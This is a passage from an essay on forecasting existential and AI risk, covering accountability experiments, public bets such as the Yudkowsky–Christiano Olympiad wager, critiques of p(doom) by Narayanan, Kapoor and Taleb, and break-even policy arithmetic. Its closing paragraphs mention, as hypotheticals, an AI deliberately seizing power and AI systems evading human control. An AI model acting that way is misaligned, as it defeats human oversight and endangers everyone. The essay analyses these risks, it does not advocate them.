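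Any of these explanations can be correct. One way to test a claim that something "almost happened" is to score everyone again as if it had. Tetlock and colleagues did this with their 25-year forecasts of border changes, supposing that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had all seceded. Errors rose slightly, but the border specialists were still no more accurate than anyone else, so three close votes or failed bids for independence couldn't explain their poor showing.

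People can also discount a correct forecast because it nearly failed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the AI systems solved were no harder than problems they could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Christiano could therefore attribute his loss to an easy set of problems. But he had given gold a much higher probability than solving the hardest problem because he knew that some years' problems might suit a machine. His 8% forecast for gold already included that possibility, so he can't also use it to reduce Yudkowsky's credit.

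"Almost happened" is too weak for Rees's case, since the event may have happened. He could also say that he had made the right mistake, because unnecessary laboratory precautions do less harm than a pandemic. Pinker had complained in advance that people see pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which gives pessimists a reason to exaggerate. The harm a disaster would do can justify precautions even when its probability is low, but it can't make a mistaken estimate accurate. Someone who believes the risk is 10% can argue for strong precautions without claiming that it is 30%.

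### Early or wrong?

Ehrlich and the authors of *AI 2027* could both say that they were early, not wrong. How good that defence is depends on how much probability the forecaster had left for a later date. Suppose Ada is 80% confident in a theory that AI will soon automate AI research. If the theory is true, she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will happen by 2027. When 2027 passes without it, her confidence should fall to

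$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2}\approx 62\%.$$

She may still reasonably believe that she was early. If she had said that the theory gave a 95% chance by 2027, her confidence would have to fall to 17%. Even with the more modest forecast, a second failure at the same odds would bring her down from 62% to 39%. (These figures assume that the event can't happen by the deadline if the theory is false.)

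A forecaster also needs to give a new date, and the steps leading up to the event should be appearing in roughly the predicted order. Lifland and Kokotajlo's defence meets this standard fairly well, because they measured how slow progress had been and said what that meant for the rest of the scenario. However, if performance on real research tasks remains far behind performance on benchmarks, a slower version of the same schedule will also fail.

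Ehrlich's remark that prices would rise eventually had no new deadline, so it couldn't be proved wrong. His 1995 offer to bet again was much better, because he could have lost again within about ten years.

### Experiments on accountability

These four disputes can't show whether accountability improves forecasts, since nobody knows what the same people would have said in private. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed psychology experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that many forms of it don't help. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reach their conclusions, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

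People who know what their audience thinks tend to say what it will like. If they have already committed to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it. Both findings are discouraging for public disputes about extinction, where participants often have well-known opinions and sympathetic followers.

The review also favoured judging people on their reasoning (process accountability) rather than their results (outcome accountability). Someone judged only on results may become anxious and defensive, and in an uncertain world a good decision can still turn out badly. But most of the experiments were short, so people had little chance to learn from their results.

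Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a longer test in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to one of four groups. One group had to answer for its accuracy, another for the quality of its reasoning, a third for both, and a control group for neither. The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Holding people accountable for accuracy improved their forecasts more than holding them accountable for reasoning did, and the difference grew as the tournament went on.

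Forecasters who had to answer for their reasoning (process accountability) shared knowledge more effectively, and people who read their explanations made more accurate forecasts as a result. Forecasters who had to answer for both their reasoning and their outcomes were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

The advantage of outcome accountability grew while forecasters were receiving results, but people who forecast extinction in 2100 won't receive any. That makes process accountability more attractive for these forecasts, although the experiment didn't test such questions. A forecaster who had to explain why she gave 6% instead of 1% might at least leave an argument that others could use.

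Taking part in a tournament may also make people's opinions more moderate. In *Forecasting Tournaments, Epistemic Humility and Attitude Depolarization*, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes (2019) argue that turning a slogan into a probability makes people consider how they might be wrong. They report that tournament participants became more moderate in their own political attitudes and in those they attributed to the other side. In the XPT, by contrast, months of forecasting and debate left the two sides nearly as far apart as before, at least in ratio terms.

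More moderate forecasts aren't always more accurate. If the true risk is 20%, a forecaster who lowers their estimate from 20% to 10% after meeting sceptics has become less accurate.

### What an opponent's forecast adds

A counter-prediction, which is an opponent's forecast on the same question, gives readers a baseline. Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast looks poor on its own, because he gave gold only a 16% chance and received a Brier penalty of 0.71. But Christiano, a well-informed opponent, gave it 8% and received a penalty of 0.85, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer to the outcome.

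Putting opposing predictions on record also makes the two sides agree on what they are predicting. Without a shared question, Yudkowsky could have claimed credit for any impressive result in mathematics, and Christiano could have said he had expected it all along. Yudkowsky complained that several of Christiano's other views described things that "could happen", such as the world economy doubling in four years before AI ends the world. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth, but the terms were awkward because Yudkowsky could win only shortly before the end of the world.

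A counter-prediction gives both sides a reason to be precise. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano invited him to name a higher figure before the contest. He didn't, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, the gold medal would have favoured him by 6.25 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, while a failure to win it would have favoured Christiano by 1.84 to 1 instead of 1.1 to 1.

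But one question could not settle their dispute. Christiano wrote in the comments, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined." If 16% was the right probability for questions like this one, it would take about 87 independent questions on average for the evidence to favour Yudkowsky by 20 to 1. Christiano also warned in advance that the Olympiad had little to do with their deeper disagreement about AI. They had looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could lose, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

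### Who has been wrong about AI?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, accuses people who warn of AI doom of exaggerating how soon AI will become powerful. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says their predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus adds that their warnings gave AI companies free publicity. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

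The passage he quotes from Mock names no forecast with a date. The table lists some that do have dates, on both sides.

| Who | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least a 16% chance of AI gold at the Olympiad | 2025 | Happened |
| XPT superforecasters | A 2.3% chance of the same | 2025 | Happened |
| *AI 2027* | A detailed path for AI progress in 2025 | 2025 | About 65–75% of the predicted pace, by its authors' own grading |
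| Colbourn | About a 50% chance that doom saves him from repaying a bet | End of 2027 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | AI may end the world before his bet with Caplan falls due | Start of 2030 | Open |
| Hubinger | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone | September 2036 | Open |
| Marcus | It "beggars belief" that a list of AI faults will all be solved in 24 to 36 months | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Open |

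None of the extinction deadlines in the table has passed, so nobody can yet call those forecasts wrong. On AI progress, Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate than the sceptical ones, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. This record doesn't fit the description "nearly without exception, wrong", although the table is a small selection and many warnings never had a date.

The charge is more reasonable if it concerns AI's effects on society, which have been small so far. Hanania finds their small size puzzling, but he makes the equivalent charge against sceptics, who have often said AI would never do something that it later did. A claim that AI will never do something can only be settled by being proved wrong, so the settled cases will all be failures. People may easily forget the sceptics who said "not by 2025" and were right.

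Marcus's claim in the table comes from a draft he wrote in the summer of 2025. It lists faults such as inventing facts, breaking the rules of chess and lacking a stable model of the world. He would be right if even one fault remained, but he gave no test for whether a fault had been solved. His bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is easier to score. If AI can do at least eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. In purely financial terms, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought he had more than a 91% chance of winning.

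Failed predictions of other disasters are also relevant, because they show how often people are wrong about the end of the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces popular fear of technological doom to the First World War, when writers began to expect ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation, but few of its examples would count as failed forecasts. In 1932 the mining writer T. A. Rickard only asked whether humanity would mend its ways, and the novelist Olaf Stapledon's account of poison gas wiping out Europe was fiction. These fears also helped to produce a disarmament movement and limits on warships. If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, that doesn't show the danger was imaginary.

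### Reputational bets and scorecards

Even people who say in advance how evidence would change their minds often change them less than they said they would. In the research for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts how likely an outcome was under their own theory and under a rival one, then went back to them after the event. When the outcome went against them, experts who drew on many ideas changed their minds by about three-fifths of the amount their own estimates implied. Those who relied on one big theory changed theirs by only about a fifth.

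Tetlock and colleagues propose a more formal version of such commitments, which they call reputational bets. These involve no money. Each side must first be able to state the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction. The two sides then design a study together and publish the probabilities they give to its possible results. Unlike a list of cruxes, a reputational bet also requires both sides to agree in advance to limit the excuses they will use afterwards.

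Their example concerns whether expertise helps with forecasts more than five years ahead. They measure the advantage of experts in standard deviations. A sceptic might expect an advantage of zero, give or take 0.1, while an optimist might expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. If both beliefs follow a bell curve, the Bayes factor for each result is:

| Advantage found in the new study | Which side it favours |
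|---|---|
| 0 | Sceptic, by 3.6 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Sceptic, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | Optimist, by 4.9 to 1 |
| 0.4 | Optimist, by about 800 to 1 |

The last row matches the advantage that Tetlock and colleagues had already found for specialists in nuclear proliferation. The sceptic's narrow range makes that result almost impossible under his theory, so he would risk much more than the optimist. A wider range would protect him, but it would also make an advantage of zero weaker evidence in his favour.

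To discourage people from backing out of their predictions, Tetlock and colleagues propose that peer reviewers fill in scorecards named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who argued that scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting less important assumptions around it. Reviewers would give one mark for how forcefully someone dismisses unwelcome results (threat deflection) and another for whether the defence produces new predictions (generativity). Someone who rejected the evidence without offering a testable reason would fail.

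For instance, optimists might blame the border specialists' poor results on how hurried the study was. Tetlock and colleagues object that the proliferation specialists did well under the same conditions. Optimists who still use the excuse should say how much accuracy would improve under better conditions. Earlier research on short-range forecasts suggests that training improves accuracy by 8% to 12% and that selecting superforecasters improves it by 25% to 40%.

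By this standard, Ehrlich's remark about the Empire State Building would score poorly, and his offer of a second bet would score better. Christiano would score well because he listed in advance what a gold medal would and wouldn't show. But these scores are subjective, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that one reviewer may see dogmatism where another sees a reasonable defence. Disputes about AI risk also have few informed reviewers who haven't already taken a side.

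### Missing predictions

Scorecards can assess only predictions people put on record. WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002), which introduced Long Bets, expressed the hope that a public archive would eventually show what kinds of people are reliably right. But the archive contains only disputes in which two people accepted the same terms. According to Gwern, making a prediction on the site costs $50, and each side of a bet must put up at least $200. Because the odds must also be even, people who consider a disaster possible but unlikely will be missing from the archive.

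People can also choose which predictions to mention. Suppose Ben privately makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one does is 88%, and if he mentions only that one, he will look perceptive. Even a complete list of public bets can make someone look like a better forecaster than he is if he accepts only bets he is very likely to win. Caplan's unbroken record in 2017 showed skill at choosing bets as well as at forecasting.

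Some people admit their mistakes without being asked. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, one of its researchers posted that in 2021 he had predicted a score of only 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic (*OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, 2025). His candour is useful, but this mistake was easy to admit because it made his own team's achievement more impressive.

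A better record would register every forecast before the outcome, with its probability and author, and keep the failures alongside the successes. Regular surveys come closer to this than bets do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people the same questions about the coming year, partly to test the view of the future behind *AI 2027*. Participants in a survey like this can't pick only the questions that suit them, though they can still decline to take part.

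## Are these probabilities good enough to guide policy?

A government that wants to reduce the risk of extinction has to decide now, using the forecasts already published, before a complete record can show who was right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advised governments not to rely on such forecasts for AI. Their advice covered the XPT's forecasts too, although they considered the XPT the best exercise of its kind.

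They object to using forecasts of AI-caused extinction as grounds for law. Someone betting on a horse can follow a hunch, but a government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, burdens people who may not share the hunch, and it owes them a reason. They don't object to forecasting in general. When AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay in October 2026, a new preface said that it is usually good to be quantitative about forecasts, and that Narayanan advises FRI's LEAP panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

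### Where a probability can come from

Car insurers justify their probabilities with past accident rates among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI-caused extinction, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

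Forecasters can use a reliable model to estimate a risk when they have no past cases to count. No one has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which nobody has a comparable model.

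The remaining possible basis for trusting these probabilities is the forecaster's own record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted elections very accurately and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe her, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. In the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no connection with beliefs about extinction, which supports their doubt.

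They also argue that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate small risks without anyone noticing. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better.

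This calculation overstates the problem's difficulty, because people in a tournament usually answer the same questions. Their scores then differ only on the rare events, and the luck on the other questions cancels out. About 100,000 shared questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Organisers could ask that many questions about dam failures and plane crashes. The results might identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but wouldn't show whether they were exaggerating the risk from AI.

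Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published forecasts are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, arguing that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their numbers. That rule doesn't make the low forecasts more accurate, though it may be fair in a political debate. They also say that anyone who uses the XPT should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, but the experts did better on AI in the XPT's later results, which weakens that advice.

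Their argument is weaker for other existential risks. Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from natural causes could be. There is very little data on nuclear war, though more than on AI takeovers. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst quoted in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, compares forecasting nuclear use to predicting a modern American election using only the results from before the electoral system changed in 1804.

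### One probability, many possible death tolls

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has a different objection, that tournaments measure the wrong thing. He and Philip Tetlock once tried to reconcile their views, and their paper *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) distinguishes yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where losses depend on how large the event is. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) quotes that paper's remark that nobody had worked out how to design a tournament to test probabilities between 0.00000001% and 1%. The calculation above suggests that the upper end of that range is testable if there are enough ordinary rare events to ask about, but the lower end can't realistically be tested.

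By 2020 the attempt at agreement had failed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called superforecasting a "masquerade". Their argument concerns fat-tailed quantities, such as deaths in pandemics and wars, for which a few enormous values account for much of the average.

Let $P_x$ be the probability that an event kills more than $x$ people, and let $K$ be the threshold in a forecasting question. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected number of deaths from events above the threshold as

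$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx.$$

A tournament estimates $P_K$, but the integral depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises, which a single yes-or-no question can't measure. Suppose every forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance to an epidemic with more than a million deaths. Suppose also that, above a million, the probability of more than $x$ deaths falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, up to a maximum of 8 billion deaths, which is everyone.

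| Tail exponent *α* | Expected deaths | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 1 in 640 million |
| 1.1 | 690,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 18 million | 1 in 900 |

The same 10% forecast is consistent with expected losses that differ by a factor of about 90. Taleb and his co-authors put *α* for pandemics and wars below 1, so the last row is the most relevant.

This objection is stronger against forecasts of catastrophe than against forecasts of extinction. A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity could kill 800 million people or nearly everyone, but extinction has only one possible death toll. It is still uncertain how bad extinction would be, because people disagree about how much future generations matter, but knowing more about the shape of the tail wouldn't settle that disagreement.

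Taleb and colleagues recommend studying extreme events directly with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from large events to larger ones. The Dutch use it to decide how high to build their dykes. But the method requires a record of large events, and there have been hardly any involving AI. When harm could spread through a whole system, as an infection does, they also want evidence that an activity is harmless before people go ahead with it. They compare this to getting off a plane while you still can if you doubt the pilot's skill.

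Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that a government can improve its estimates and also prepare for the worst. It can't prepare fully for every danger, so it has to set priorities based partly on how likely it thinks each danger is. If it refused to judge likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Taleb's restriction to dangers that spread excludes some of these stories, but it sets no probability below which a government can ignore the others.

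Tetlock and his co-authors concede that their methods for improving forecasts may help less as events become rarer. They also cite the 2013 paper as recognising that the two approaches complement each other, but Taleb and colleagues say it meant "the exact opposite".

### The numbers people use anyway

Ezra Karger argues that officials who discuss these risks already rely on forecasts, even if nobody states them. Officials who hold a hearing about AI and biological weapons, for example, assume that the risk is big enough to deserve one. If people publish their probabilities, others can see where they disagree and say whether they are more or less worried than the experts.

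*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post by a product manager at Metaculus, makes a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that when they favour policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", they are also expressing a probability, but with a word that readers may interpret very differently. In the post's example, Metaculus users together gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before it happened. Over the same period, headlines and politicians' statements ranged from a flat no to "probably won't" to a "distinct possibility". The numbers were easier to compare, although this was also a question whose outcome everyone could check within weeks.

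Giving probabilities as numbers can expose contradictions that words such as "very unlikely" and "more worried" would hide. Another example in the post shows this, though its author may not have intended it. It describes someone who puts the risk of AI-caused extinction at one in a million and gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates break the rule for cruxes described earlier, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

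Karger and colleagues claim that even modest improvements in judgement, limited to the next one to five years, could save an enormous number of lives in expectation. They consider a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills 600 million people. Better warnings that reduced the chance of that war by a tenth of a percentage point would save 600,000 lives on average. But a more accurate forecast saves lives only if it changes a decision and the new decision works.

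### One decision at three probabilities

Take a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes human extinction this century. If *p* is the risk, *H* is the harm that extinction would do and *C* is the cost of the measure, it is worth adopting when

$$\frac{pH}{10} > C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{10C}{H}.$$

Suppose a government values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $100,000, which is low by rich-country standards, and ignores future generations. The harm is then $800 trillion. The table compares three possible costs against the XPT superforecasters' probability of 0.38%, the AI specialists' 3%, and the 20% given by the worried participants in FRI's follow-up study. The 20% also covers unrecoverable collapse.

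| Cost of the measure | Break-even risk | Adopt at 0.38%? | Adopt at 3%? | Adopt at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.125% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1.25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 12.5% | No | No | Yes |

The three estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, but all of them justify the cheapest measure, so a government could adopt it without deciding which estimate is right. However, the sceptics in the follow-up study gave a median of 0.12%, which is just too low to justify that measure, and at least a quarter of the XPT's superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. For anyone that sceptical, a measure would be worthwhile only if its other benefits, such as preventing ordinary cyberattacks, covered its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which suit a wide range of estimates.

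The trillion-dollar measure would lose about $0.7 trillion if the risk were 0.38% and gain $1.4 trillion if it were 3%. A government that thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would adopt it, for an average gain of about $0.35 trillion. If the government could find out which estimate was right, it would adopt the measure only when the risk was 3%, and the average gain would double to $0.7 trillion. That information would be worth about $350 billion for this decision, but nothing for the $100 billion measure, which the government would adopt either way.

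The same reasoning settles part of the dispute between Taleb and Tetlock. Taleb and his co-authors ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. In the table, the same change would affect none of the three decisions. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent American president would have done if early warnings in the autumn of 2019 had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. A rise like that would reverse the decision on the trillion-dollar measure.

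A government that can't choose between the estimates can average them. With equal weights, the average is 7.8%. If it ignored the AI specialists and gave the superforecasters' figure nine times as much weight as the worried group's 20%, the average would still be 2.3%, enough to justify spending a trillion dollars. Even a small chance that the worried group is right can therefore largely determine the decision, which is a reason to examine how that group arrived at its number.

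The value placed on the future can matter more than the probability. If the government counted future generations and therefore valued the harm a thousand times higher, even the $10 trillion measure would break even at a risk of 0.0125%, and all three estimates would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is to exist. People who find that conclusion absurd disagree about values, which better forecasting won't resolve.

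These calculations assume that the measure works. If there were a 40% chance that it would backfire and raise the risk by a tenth, the expected reduction would fall from a tenth to a fiftieth, and every break-even figure would be five times higher. If that chance were 50%, the expected reduction would be zero, and no level of risk could justify the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader replied below their essay that if the risk is impossible to estimate, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Restrictions might still raise the risk, but the unreliability of the forecasts doesn't establish that they would.

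Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and that it is unclear what a p(doom) figure assumes about efforts to prevent the disaster. For asteroids, forecasters can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. Including the chance that people would divert the asteroid would give a lower figure, but that figure would be too low if a government took it as a reason not to prepare. For AI, it is hard even to say what doing nothing would mean, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them.

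### What officials and funders have done with them

There is little public evidence that extinction forecasts have changed a policy. The best-documented case involves a funder, Coefficient Giving, which paid for FRI's follow-up study when it was called Open Philanthropy. The useful findings in this case were short-range forecasts and the reasons for disagreement, rather than the probability of extinction. XPT participants had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and progress on those benchmarks turned out to have little to do with their disagreement about AI's impact. According to Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, these findings helped inspire the funder to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and its public announcement cites the XPT.

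Rosenberg says that FRI has also influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, he says, so outsiders can't check how much difference the advice made or whether it was good. He admits that forecasting research has had far less impact than he had hoped. Karger agrees that subjective forecasts have less evidence of usefulness so far than weather forecasts, which have clearly saved lives. He thinks officials are reluctant to rely on an unexplained number from strangers.

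Officials who quote a number may also misunderstand it, as happened with Ord's estimate in the Australian Treasury speech mentioned earlier. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at 15% and called herself a techno-optimist. Under the table's assumptions, a 15% risk would justify spending $10 trillion to remove a tenth of it. Zou and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, where officials see a 3% forecast and assume the event won't happen, or postpone a decision until they have a more reliable forecast.

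### Learning from smaller losses

Harford wonders whether people exchange p(doom) figures to avoid serious conversations about AI. He gives the example of a mainframe computer company whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been accurate, but they hadn't thought enough about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

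He sees more promise in AIRO's questions about smaller disasters, which start at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe losses of that size and might learn something from them about the larger risks. Astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids this way, and it would provide some data for Taleb's methods.

The extrapolation would still be very uncertain. Suppose AI accidents that killed more than a thousand people happened once a decade. If the probability of larger death tolls fell with an *α* of 0.5, an accident that killed at least 800 million people would happen about once every 9,000 years. With an *α* of 0.3, it would happen about once every 600 years. Telling those two values apart would take many accidents, and AI systems would be changing in the meantime.

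An AI takeover might also have different causes from ordinary accidents. Large and small asteroids obey the same physics, but a faulty medical system that kills a thousand patients isn't a smaller version of an AI that deliberately seizes power. Smaller incidents in which AI systems evaded human control would be more relevant, but a count of deaths would leave out those in which nobody died.
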